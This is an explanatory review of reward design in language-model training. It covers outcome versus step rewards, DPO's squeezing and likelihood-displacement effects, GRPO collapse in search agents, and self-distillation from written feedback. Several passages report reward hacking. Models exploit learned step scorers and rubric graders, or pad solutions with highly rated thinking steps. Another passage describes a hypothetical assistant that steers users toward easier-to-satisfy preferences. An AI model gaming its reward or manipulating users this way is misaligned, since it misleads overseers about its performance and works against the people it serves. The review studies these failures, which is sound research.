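Lightman and colleagues (2023) found a clearer advantage for step labels in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They used MATH, a harder set of problems, and had people judge each step of model-written solutions, producing a dataset of 800,000 step labels called PRM800K. With a reward model trained on these labels, their system solved 78% of a representative subset of the test problems. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) reports an improvement of about 8% over outcome supervision, which implies that the system solved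 about 72% with the outcome-trained reward model.

But Lightman and colleagues used their reward model to choose among finished solutions. The model that wrote those solutions was not trained on the reward model's scores, so it had no opportunity to learn to exploit the reward model's weaknesses. Their result therefore leaves open whether step scores would make a good reward in reinforcement learning.

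### Why DeepSeek rewarded only the answer

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a large model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning and no human solutions. A program checked each final answer, or ran test cases if the task was to write code. The model earned a second, equally weighted reward for putting its reasoning between designated markers, but nothing graded the reasoning itself. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

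DeepSeek trained its model with GRPO for 10,400 steps. At each step, the model wrote 16 solutions to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million checked solutions.

DeepSeek also tried step-level reward models and abandoned them for three reasons. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. It is also hard to tell whether a given step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. Finally, DeepSeek found that a learned step scorer "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and that retraining it takes computing power and complicates the whole process. DeepSeek agrees that such scorers are good at ranking finished answers, which is how Lightman and colleagues used theirs, but found that in large-scale training the benefits did not justify the added computation and complexity.

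This is a developer's account of what worked, and it gives no figures for the abandoned attempts. The researchers say it doesn't rule out success with step scorers. It is persuasive mainly because the simpler reward worked so well.

The simpler reward also had side effects. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, particularly English and Chinese. As in Uesato and colleagues' face mask example, the reward for a correct final answer did not depend on the quality of the reasoning before it. For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the researchers added a reward for the proportion of words in the target language. In their tests, this made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance.

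Rewarding only the final answer also failed to meaningfully improve smaller models on AIME. DeepSeek first tried it on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and their answers grew longer and more repetitive instead. A likely reason is that a final-answer reward can only reinforce successes, and a weak model rarely solves hard problems.

### The case for a coarse signal

People who prefer outcome rewards argue that they are reliable, not that they carry more information. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, points out that a checking program gives the same answer the same score every time, instantly and almost for free. Developers know exactly what the program computes, so they can work out what it encourages. Reward hacking is also easier against a learned reward model than against a checking program.

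The loss of detail matters less with enough data, because undeserved credit and blame tend to average out over many samples. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, if the training data cover the relevant possibilities well enough, learning from outcomes may need more data than learning from steps, but by a factor that grows only polynomially with the number of steps, not exponentially. That factor can still be large. If it were the square of the number of steps, a 30-step solution would require 900 times as much data.

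The same paper shows how to recover step scores from outcomes. Suppose a model completes a half-written solution ten times and gets the right answer eight times. It then adds one more step, completes the solution ten times from there, and succeeds only twice. The new step has cut the chance of success by 0.6, so −0.6 is a reasonable score for it, and nobody had to judge the step. This difference is called the step's advantage, and the paper proves that it can serve as an optimal step-level reward. *PRO-Step* (2026) names two methods from 2024, OmegaPRM and Math-Shepherd, that label steps from outcomes in broadly this way. The drawback is the computing power required, since every step needs its own set of completions.

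*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) describes step scorers trained only on whether final answers were right, using 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each. Adding step-level data did not improve the scorers further. This supports the idea that outcome labels can replace step labels in mathematics, but the scorers were again tested on selecting finished answers.

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* concludes that if outcomes are enough in principle, any advantage of step labels in practice must come from the algorithm. Step labels may still help, because developers train with the algorithms they have, often on a handful of attempts per question.

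### Step rewards in reinforcement learning since 2025

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) report one of the better results for step rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model, on GSM8K using GRPO. One run rewarded the final answer. Another rewarded the proportion of steps whose calculations matched those in a reference solution, and penalized solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. Other runs mixed the two rewards. They measured accuracy on 1,319 test problems and examined the reasoning on 45 of them.

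| Reward | Accuracy | Logically valid solutions | Average deviation from reference length, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 53.75% | 40% | 3.64 |
| Steps only | 63.73% | 22% | 6.49 |
| 90% steps, 10% final answer | 61.10% | 60% | 3.49 |

Step rewards raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, but the reasoning got worse. The model wrote long solutions that sometimes repeated steps or contradicted themselves. The share of steps matching the reference was 64%, compared with 77% under final-answer rewards, even though the step-reward training directly rewarded this share. The paper's measurements contradict its abstract, which describes the reasoning as more valid and closer to the reference length. The difference in validity needs confirmation because the test had only 45 problems and the difference is between 10 solutions and 18.

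The mixed reward in the table kept most of the gain in accuracy and had the most valid solutions. A mixture with the weights reversed, 10% for steps and 90% for the final answer, scored 49.30%, which was worse than rewarding the final answer alone. The researchers suggest that the two signals conflicted, though this doesn't explain why the other mixture did well.

It is also doubtful that the accuracy gain came from showing the model where its mistakes were. Palandye and colleagues combined the step scores into one number per solution, and GRPO gave every token in that solution the same advantage. The step checks added partial credit, which matters because the model wrote only five solutions per problem. If it can solve a problem one time in ten, all five attempts fail 59% of the time, and the model then learns nothing from a final-answer reward. With partial credit, a nearly correct solution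 can still score higher than a nonsensical one.

These step checks also relied on reference solutions, so there was no learned scorer to exploit. *Stop Summation* (2025) used a learned scorer and found that crediting each step with its own score plus all later ones raised the probability of steps containing only thinking about the problem, which the scorer rated highly. This crediting also lowered the probability of incorrect attempts at a solution. Eventually the model produced only thinking steps and never solved the problem.

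Their remedy replaces the sum with the minimum:

$$G_t=\min(r_t,\,r_{t+1},\dots,r_n)$$

Here $r_t$ is the score of step $t$, $n$ is the number of steps, and $G_t$ is the credit that step $t$ receives. Suppose four steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.7. Under summation, the first step's credit is 2.5. If the model inserts two empty thinking steps that score 0.9 each, the credit rises to 4.3. Under the minimum, the first step's credit is 0.1 in both cases, because padding can't improve the worst step. In the researchers' example, the minimum rule reduced the probability of every step, and reduced that of the first incorrect step most.

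The failure is therefore stronger evidence against adding up step scores than against using them at all. But combining the scores differently doesn't make the scorer accurate. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that existing step scorers typically fail on mathematics harder than GSM8K and MATH. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly on a step scorer can exploit its systematic errors, and proposes using a verifier to control the step scores instead of making them the main reward.

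Another approach is to check steps with a program. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) observes that learned step scorers bring back the weakness that checked answers had removed. It proposes that the model instead build solutions from operations with declared input and output types, so that a program can check each step against those types without step labels. A purely structural test can't catch every error, though, because a step can return the wrong number and still have the right type.

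*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) comes closest to an exact check. In its tasks, the model makes decisions under executable policy rules and cites reasons, and a program can tell whether each reason bears on the decision. Rewards for the decision alone saturated within a few training steps, leaving the model almost nothing to learn from. Checking the reasons as well could in principle let it keep learning, but training on the exact rewards brought no significant gain in a test of transfer.

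### Answers that no program can check

Most human ratings concern answers that have no reference solution, such as a cover letter or advice about a quarrel. *What Broke & Why* acknowledges that programs mostly can't verify open-ended helpfulness. So when DeepSeek trained the full DeepSeek-R1 model, it had to use learned reward models for general requests. It included preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning, because longer training on them risked reward hacking.

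More accurate graders make training scores somewhat more reliable. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models trained to answer medical and scientific questions, with another AI model grading each answer against a list of criteria. The weaker grader agreed with a reference panel on 76–82% of judgements. Its scores rose sharply in training, while the panel's scores rose much less and then levelled off. A grader that agreed with the panel 92% of the time reduced the gap between the two sets of scores but did not close it.

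*PRO-Step* notes that research on step scorers is still mostly about formal reasoning, where correctness follows from logic. The paper studies answering questions from retrieved documents, where a scorer must also judge whether the documents support each step.

Uesato and colleagues expect outcome and process feedback to diverge more outside mathematics, because bad behaviour can earn good ratings there. They give the hypothetical example of an assistant that is trained on users' overall satisfaction and learns to steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rated each action on its merits, a later change in their preferences would not increase the reward for the action that caused it.

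Individual users also supply far less data than a checking program does. DeepSeek could compare 16 attempts at the same question and repeat this thousands of times. A person using a chatbot usually sees one answer and may not rate it. A developer can pool ratings from millions of people, but those people will have asked different questions and applied different standards. Pooling also can't correct an error that most raters share.

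## How penalizing a bad answer can lower the probability of good ones

An accurate penalty, applied to exactly the word that was wrong, can still make a better word less likely. One reason is that the probability a penalty takes from one token goes to others, and the penalty doesn't specify which. The other is that a model represents similar answers in similar ways, so making a bad answer less likely can also make a similar good one less likely.

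### Penalizing one word

To choose a token, a language model first computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_j=\frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

A penalty on token $y$ moves the logits in the direction that lowers $\log p_y$. The derivative of $\log p_y$ is $1-p_y$ with respect to the token's own logit and $-p_j$ with respect to any other. If training could adjust the logits directly, a penalty of step size $\eta$ would therefore change them by

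$$\Delta z_y=-\eta\,(1-p_y),\qquad \Delta z_j=+\eta\,p_j\quad\text{for } j\neq y$$

Every other logit rises, and the likeliest alternative rises most.

Suppose each gas is a single token and, when asked for the third most common gas in the atmosphere, the model gives carbon dioxide a probability of 0.60, argon 0.30 and helium 0.10. A reader penalizes helium, with $\eta=1$.

| | Carbon dioxide | Argon | Helium |
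|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Change in logit | +0.60 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| Probability after | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.03 |

The reader was right about helium, but argon, the correct answer, has become less likely, although nobody penalized it. Its logit went up, but carbon dioxide's went up by more. For a small step, an alternative $j$ gains probability only if

$$p_j>\sum_k p_k^2-p_y$$

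Here the right-hand side is 0.46 − 0.10 = 0.36, which is below carbon dioxide's probability and above argon's.

If the reader penalizes carbon dioxide instead, the right-hand side is negative and both alternatives gain probability. With $\eta=1$, carbon dioxide and argon end at 0.44 each and helium at 0.12. A small penalty on the most likely token always raises the alternatives, because the sum of the squared probabilities can't exceed the largest probability. The problem arises when the penalized token was already unlikely. The penalty doesn't weaken as the token becomes rarer, since the token's logit still drops by nearly $\eta$. If helium's probability were almost zero, with carbon dioxide at 0.60 and argon at 0.40, penalizing helium would remove almost no probability from it but would still cut argon to 0.35.

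A correction that includes the right answer avoids this. If the reader writes "argon" and the developer raises its probability with the same step size, that probability rises from 0.30 to 0.59.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. For a simple classifier in which only the last layer is trained, they prove that penalizing an option always lowers its probability and always raises that of the most likely other option. The effect on the remaining options depends on the starting probabilities. Their probabilities tend to fall if one option already dominates, and fall further if the penalized option was unlikely to begin with.

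In a simulation with 50 options, Ren and Sutherland found that penalizing the most likely option moved its probability to a few other likely ones and hardly changed the rest. Penalizing an option with a probability of about 1 in 100,000 sharply raised the probability of the most likely option and lowered that of all the others, including several that had been fairly likely.

Language models are vulnerable to the second case because they usually concentrate their probability on a few tokens out of tens of thousands. DPO adds to the risk when the rejected answers are off-policy (written by a person or another model), because the model being trained may assign them a very low probability even before the penalty. On-policy answers, which the model generates itself, tend to have a higher probability.

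Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, which are now small and dated. They trained each model on 5,000 preference pairs. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, rephrasings of both, answers to other questions, and random sentences. Almost all of these became less likely during DPO. The lost probability went to whichever token was already most likely at each position, and the total log-probability of those tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data. The most likely tokens don't necessarily make a good answer, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration could explain why models sometimes start repeating phrases after preference training.

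Their counterintuitive remedy was to train a model, before DPO, to imitate the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones, so that the rejected answers would no longer be unlikely when DPO began penalizing them. Before DPO, this model was slightly worse than one prepared in the usual way, winning about 47% of comparisons. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude 3. Their account predicts this improvement, though the additional training data might have helped in other ways.

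Later work has found the effect in other settings. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) studies models that process images and text, and traces the effect to rejected answers that the model can already easily tell apart from the preferred ones. The paper argues that DPO, which is meant to make smaller updates on such pairs, often doesn't reduce them enough. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies Ren and Sutherland's method of analysis to models that refuse harmless requests.

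### When the preferred answer falls too

The softmax arithmetic can't account for everything that happens in DPO. Suppose the reader states a preference for argon over helium. DPO raises one and lowers the other after the same prompt, and the incidental changes to the remaining logits cancel:

$$\Delta z_{\text{argon}}=+\eta,\qquad \Delta z_{\text{helium}}=-\eta,\qquad \Delta z_{\text{carbon dioxide}}=0$$

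With $\eta=1$, argon rises from 0.30 to 0.56. If training adjusted logits directly, a preferred answer of one token would always gain.

In real models, training often widens the gap between the preferred and rejected answers as intended, but makes the preferred answer less likely too. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They reproduced it even with a single prompt and one-token answers. The prompt contained a statement, and the model had to reply whether it agreed. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred answer's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

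| Model | Preference trained | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | "yes" and other spellings |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

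The shift in the first row is harmless because the probability went to another form of the same word. In the other rows, some of the probability went to words with the opposite meaning. This happened when the preferred and rejected words were close in meaning.

The explanation lies one stage before the logits. A model summarizes the text so far in a list of numbers, the hidden embedding $h$. Each token $z$ has its own fixed-length list, $W_z$, and its logit is the inner product of the two lists, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. A change to $h$ therefore changes every logit at once. Training on a preference for $y^+$ over $y^-$ moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}$, and this changes the logit of any token $z$ in proportion to

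$$\langle W_z,\;W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}\rangle$$

An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Each word is represented by two numbers, the first for agreement and the second for emphasis, with "Yes" at (2, 0), "No" at (−2, 0) and "Never" at (−3, 1). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (1, −1). Moving $h$ by that amount changes the logit of "Yes" by +2, of "No" by −2 and of "Never" by −4. "No" is now further ahead of "Never", which was the only goal, but "Yes" has gained the most because moving from "Never" towards "No" also moves $h$ towards agreement.

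"No" fell in this example because its inner product with "Never" is 6, while its inner product with itself is only 4. Razin and colleagues derive a similar comparison for whole answers, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES}=\Big\langle \sum_{k} h^+_k,\;\sum_{k'} h^-_{k'}\Big\rangle-\Big\|\sum_{k} h^+_k\Big\|^2$$

Here $h^+_k$ is the hidden embedding from which the model predicts token $k$ of the preferred answer, and $h^-_{k'}$ is the corresponding embedding for token $k'$ of the rejected answer. The first term measures how similarly the model represents the two answers. The second is the preferred answer's similarity to itself. Training on a pair with a higher score should lower the preferred answer's probability more.

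To test this, the researchers ranked the pairs in a public preference dataset by score, took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, and trained a model on each group separately. Training on higher-scoring groups lowered the preferred answers' probability more, in the predicted order, while training on low-scoring groups raised it. How much the two answers differed in wording did not predict displacement, so a developer can't find the risky pairs just by comparing their text.

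This matters for targeted corrections because rewriting one sentence produces two very similar answers. CH-Wang and colleagues found that DPO on nearly identical drafts sometimes ruined the model. Likelihood displacement is a plausible cause, although they didn't measure CHES scores.

### Training a model to refuse, and getting compliance

Razin and colleagues then set out to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every request in SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests. Another model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. If only one answer was a refusal, it became the preferred one. Otherwise, a reward model chose between them. The researchers then trained each model on its own pairs with DPO.

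The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Both models' rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. Nothing in the training rewarded helpfulness, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain these drops.

The training pairs caused the problem. These models already refused most unsafe requests, so for more than 70% of the prompts both answers were refusals. Training on such a pair lowers the probability of the slightly worse refusal, much as the single-token experiment lowered the probability of "Never" in favour of "No". The lost probability went to answers that complied. Training only on pairs of refusals, or only on pairs in which both answers complied, lowered refusal rates about as much as training on all the pairs.

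To prevent the drop in refusal rates, the researchers kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores. They adjusted the scores for length, because CHES scores tend to be higher when the rejected answer is longer. Most of the pairs with two refusals or two compliant answers scored higher than the pairs with one of each. Training on the pairs they kept raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but the refusal rate fell again when they kept more. Adding a term to the loss that directly rewards the preferred answer also prevented the drop, though it raised refusal rates less than filtering did.

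The raters' judgements in this experiment may all have been sound, since one refusal can be better than another. But a comparison of whole answers can record only which refusal was worse, not that refusing was right.

### Correct steps inside wrong solutions

GRPO trains on newly written answers instead of fixed pairs. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* finds a milder form of the same problem in GRPO and calls it lazy likelihood displacement. An update that should make the correct answers more likely barely raises their probability, or even lowers it.

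The researchers tested three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Each model wrote eight solutions per problem, and the researchers kept the problems that had both correct and incorrect solutions. For each of these problems, they made a single GRPO update, measured the change in the log-probability of the correct solutions, and restored the original model before the next problem. They then repeated the test with every negative advantage set to zero, which removed the penalties. Without them, the log-probability of the correct solutions rose much more on the whole, in many cases several times as much.

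The smallest gains came on problems where the wrong solutions were almost right, or had the right answer in the wrong format. Such solutions contain steps that correct ones also need. GRPO's normalization can increase the penalty on these steps. If six of eight solutions are right, each right one has an advantage of about +0.58, while each wrong one has an advantage of about −1.73, which applies to its correct steps as well as its mistakes.

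A model trained without penalties, only on its correct solutions, scored 1.3% lower on average than one trained with ordinary GRPO, and on some problems the penalties had helped make correct solutions more likely. The researchers therefore kept the penalties but reduced them for the tokens in wrong solutions that would most lower the probability of correct ones. Their method, NTHR, finds these tokens by comparing the hidden embeddings in the wrong and correct solutions, weighted by how similar the model's prediction errors are at each point. The tokens were often key reasoning steps. The method improved results on mathematics benchmarks for models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. It uses only final-answer labels, but in effect recovers some of the information a person would provide by marking the faulty step.

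A test of single updates can't show what happens over a whole training run, because it misses how small changes accumulate. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) raises this objection to studies of individual updates in general.

### Collapse in search agents

Those changes can accumulate until training fails. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) studied models that answer questions by querying a search engine and reading the results. Several teams had reported that GRPO training collapses in this setting, while PPO stays comparatively stable.

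Deng and colleagues tracked Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct during training. At first the reward rose while the probability of correct responses stayed flat. That probability declined slowly from about step 60 to step 120, but the decline was not visible in the reward, which kept rising. After step 120 the probability dropped sharply, the updates grew enormous, and the model broke down, producing nonsensical tokens instead of its first search query. In this phase, a single update lowered the probability of the correct responses on more than half of the questions tested.

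Text shared by correct and incorrect responses was again part of the cause. The model begins each response with a search query. By step 140, about 60% of the responses that ended in a wrong answer began with a query that found the same documents as the query in a correct response. Training applied the full penalty to each of those good queries for a mistake made later. The probability of the opening query fell faster than that of the text after it.

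The search results worsened the decline because the model hadn't written them, and unfamiliar text made its predictions of what to write next less certain. Penalties on unlikely text have larger effects, as in the softmax example, so each round of decline made the next one steeper, a pattern Deng and colleagues call a death spiral.

Their remedy adds a second term to the training objective. The term applies only when the probability of a whole action, such as a query, has fallen, and it affects only the tokens responsible for the fall. Average scores across seven question-answering benchmarks were 45.2% higher than with plain GRPO for a 3-billion-parameter model and 37.1% higher for a 7-billion-parameter model. These are relative gains over a method that tends to collapse in this setting, so they largely measure the benefit of avoiding collapse.

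### Training on wrong answers alone

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) found in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* that a model trained only on penalties can do very well, which is surprising given the problems described above. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems, using a program to check eight attempts at each. One run penalized wrong attempts and ignored right ones, while another rewarded right attempts and ignored wrong ones. The GRPO and PPO runs used both rewards and penalties.

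The table shows the percentage of test problems each model solved at least once in a given number of attempts. A high percentage for one attempt means the model is accurate, while a high percentage for 256 attempts means it can still find many different solutions.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
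| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |

Penalties alone produced nearly all of the gain in accuracy without reducing variety. Rewards alone made the model more accurate on one attempt but left it unable to solve some problems that the untrained model could. The AIME figures for 256 attempts are weaker evidence than the MATH figures, because AIME has only 30 problems and the methods differ by three at most. Results were similar for a second model, Qwen3-4B, where penalties alone matched GRPO and rewards alone brought no improvement.

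The gas example shows how a model can learn the right answer without any reward for it. Suppose the model draws its own answers, and a program penalizes both carbon dioxide and helium. Carbon dioxide comes up in 60% of attempts and helium in 10%. With a step size of 1, the average changes in the logits per attempt are

$$\text{carbon dioxide: } -0.18,\qquad \text{argon: } +0.21,\qquad \text{helium: } -0.03$$

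The penalties on helium still lower the probability of argon, but the penalties on carbon dioxide are six times as frequent and more than offset this. Rewarding argon and ignoring the other two answers would give exactly the same averages. This holds whenever answers are graded only as right or wrong, because any probability that wrong answers lose must go to right ones. The two one-sided runs therefore had the same objective, and the differences in the table must come from practical details, such as learning from only eight attempts per problem and making several updates on each batch.

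In Zhu and colleagues' own explanation, rewarding one correct solution lowers the probability of everything else the model might have written, including correct solutions it didn't try, while penalizing a wrong solution leaves those alternatives open. The penalty on a token is also proportional to $1-p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gave that token, so a word the model was 99% sure of, such as a routine piece of grammar, gets about a hundredth of the full penalty. This protects much of the faultless text in a wrong answer. Once the model stops making a mistake, the penalties for it also stop.

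Zhu and colleagues also found that the model trained only on penalties began to get worse after hundreds of updates. This did not happen when they also rewarded right answers, with the rewards weighted a tenth as much as the penalties. That version solved 76.6% of MATH problems in one attempt and 96.7% within 256 attempts. The experiments used mainly Qwen models, which were already strong at mathematics, and they leave open whether the result holds for graded or subjective rewards.

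### What could reconcile the findings

Some of the conflict arises because the studies measure different things. The displacement studies track the probability of particular correct answers, while Zhu and colleagues count how often the model is right. A mathematics problem has many correct solutions, and any one of them can become less likely while their total probability rises. The search agents' reward kept rising for about 60 steps while their correct responses became less likely, so such a fall isn't always a sign of harm.

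The source of the penalized answers also matters. Ren and Sutherland expect on-policy answers to cause less squeezing, since the penalty then falls mostly on tokens the model favours. Having the model write the answers isn't enough, because Razin and colleagues' models also wrote their own and still lost most of their refusals in one case. But they wrote those answers once, before training began, so the data gained no new compliant answers to penalize as compliance became more likely. Zhu and colleagues' model kept making new attempts, so if a penalty shifted probability to a different mistake, the model would soon make that mistake and the program would penalize it.

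That self-correction depends on a reliable check. The program penalized only wrong answers, but in the refusal experiment, most of the penalized answers were refusals, which the training was meant to produce.

Training the search agents still failed, even with fresh answers and a reliable check. Their wrong responses often began with the same good query as the right ones, and search results repeatedly interrupted the model's own text. Mathematics solutions written in one go have fewer of these problems, but the nearly correct solutions in the GRPO study show that they still have some. The length of training may also matter, since penalties alone eventually made Zhu and colleagues' model worse.

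Finally, the effect of a penalty depends on what else the model might say. Lowering the probability of a wrong answer helps if right answers are among the most likely alternatives, as they often are for a Qwen model doing school mathematics. If the most likely alternative is another mistake, the penalty can make that mistake more probable. Variety helps by keeping several alternatives possible, and Zhu and colleagues found that a model trained only with penalties kept about as much variety as it had before that training.

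These studies differ in several of the conditions at once, so they don't show which condition matters most. But training on a stored collection of thumbs-down ratings resembles the refusal experiment more than the mathematics one, because an earlier version of the model produced the rated answers and no program can check what the new version produces instead.

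## Telling the model what went wrong, at the point where it happened

A penalty makes one answer less likely but doesn't specify which other answers should become more likely. Written feedback can specify this, if developers can convert it into a number for each token. Much of the 2026 research on this uses self-distillation from feedback, which relies on a language model's ability to often correct an answer when its input includes a complaint about that answer.

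### From a complaint to an advantage for each token

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether water is wet and wants a YES or NO. The model replies, "YES, water is wet," and the user writes back, "I said YES or NO only." Training on this exchange takes four steps.

1. As the model writes its answer, the software records the probability of each token.
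2. The software adds the complaint to the original question, with a note that it is a future message to use as guidance.
3. The model processes its old answer again with the complaint in its input. It writes nothing new, and only computes how likely each token of that answer would now be.
4. The change in each token's log-probability becomes that token's advantage.

As a formula, this is

$$A_i=\log\frac{P_i^{\text{after}}}{P_i^{\text{before}}}$$

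where $P_i^{\text{before}}$ is the probability of token $i$ from step 1, and $P_i^{\text{after}}$ is its probability from step 3, with the complaint in the input. Suppose the model gives "YES" a probability of 0.7 with or without the complaint. Its advantage is zero. The comma after it had a probability of 0.6, but the complaint makes stopping there much more likely, and the comma falls to 0.03. Its advantage is ln(0.03/0.6), or about −3. Training leaves the answer alone and penalizes the running on, although nobody marked the comma.

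Researchers call the model with the feedback in its input the teacher and the model without it the student. Both are the same network, or nearly so. The fullest version of the method compares their probabilities for every possible next token, not only for the one in the answer, and trains the student to minimize the KL divergence between the two. If $p_j$ is the student's probability for token $j$ and $q_j$ is the teacher's, a step of size $\eta$ changes the logits by

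$$\Delta z_j=\eta\,p_j\Big(\log\frac{q_j}{p_j}+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\Big)$$

Suppose a reader's explanation changes the model's probabilities for the third most common gas from 60% carbon dioxide, 30% argon and 10% helium to 5%, 90% and 5%. The table shows one update with $\eta=1$ and, for comparison, the update from forward cross-entropy, which changes each logit by $q_j-p_j$.

| | Carbon dioxide | Argon | Helium |
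|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Teacher, with the explanation | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| Student after the KL update | 28.5% | 60.8% | 10.6% |
| Student after the cross-entropy update | 35.0% | 55.3% | 9.6% |

Argon's probability doubles, whereas penalizing helium alone would have lowered it. But the KL update also makes helium slightly more likely, even though the teacher considers it less likely than the student does. In *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad show more generally that an update with the usual self-distillation objectives can raise the probability of a worse action even if the teacher is better than the student. They prove that forward cross-entropy avoids this problem, and report better results with it in science, mathematics and coding.

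### Error messages from failed programs

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) named the method Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The feedback came from running the model's code. A typical message reported a division by zero, with the line number and the input that caused it. If another attempt at the same problem had succeeded, the teacher received that attempt too.

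SDPO raised accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8%, while an improved version of GRPO, which learned only from whether the tests passed, reached 41.2%. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts.

That gain could come from the content of the feedback or from assigning a separate advantage to each token. To find out, Hübotter and colleagues averaged SDPO's advantages over each answer, so that every token received the same number, as in GRPO. This version still beat GRPO, so the content of the feedback helped on its own. Restoring separate advantages for the tokens improved results further, and assigning them to the 100 most likely alternatives at each position helped most. The feedback included both error messages and successful attempts. After 60 training steps, accuracy was 39.9% with error messages alone, 42.6% with successful attempts alone, and 48.3% with both.

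Error messages are most valuable when every attempt fails, because GRPO then gives the model nothing to learn from. On nine problems that Qwen3-8B almost never solved, SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of runs. Sampling repeatedly from the model without training it further succeeded in 41.5% of runs, and keeping the error messages in one long conversation succeeded in 35.6%.

How well the approach works depends on how well the model can use feedback. SDPO's lead over GRPO grew with model size in the Qwen3 family, but SDPO did worse than GRPO on the older 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

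Hübotter and colleagues also tested the programming models on four unrelated measures: following format rules, answering hard requests, creative writing and general knowledge. The average score fell from 43.5 to 42.4 with SDPO and to 41.8 with GRPO. Much of the loss was in creative writing, which fell from 13.7 to 11.1 with SDPO and to 10.8 with GRPO. The model trained with SDPO learned more about programming and forgot slightly less.

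### Critiques from a larger model

Some feedback, such as advice to take a different approach, is harder to apply to the original answer token by token. Song and colleagues instead have the model write a second answer after reading a critique. One of their methods, self-distillation, trains the model to give the second answer straight away, without the critique. The other, feedback modeling, trains it to predict the critique from the question and the first answer.

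The self-distillation method needs a suitable baseline. Suppose the model solves a puzzle in two of ten first attempts, and all ten second attempts are right. If the baseline is the average reward of the second attempts, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from its corrections. Song and colleagues instead use the average reward of the first attempts, 0.2, so each corrected answer has an advantage of 0.8.

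They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using critiques from Qwen3-235B, which has about 29 times as many parameters. The table shows the trained model's scores on its first answers, which it wrote without a critique. Story scores are out of 10, and the rest are percentages.

| | Before training | GRPO, one answer | GRPO, two answers | Self-distillation | Feedback modeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
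| Binary Matrix (puzzles) | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| MATH500, after training on DAPO problems | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

In the run labelled "GRPO, two answers", the model also received critiques and earned rewards for its second answers. On most tasks, that barely improved its first answers. A model can learn to use a critique without learning to avoid the mistake in its first answer.

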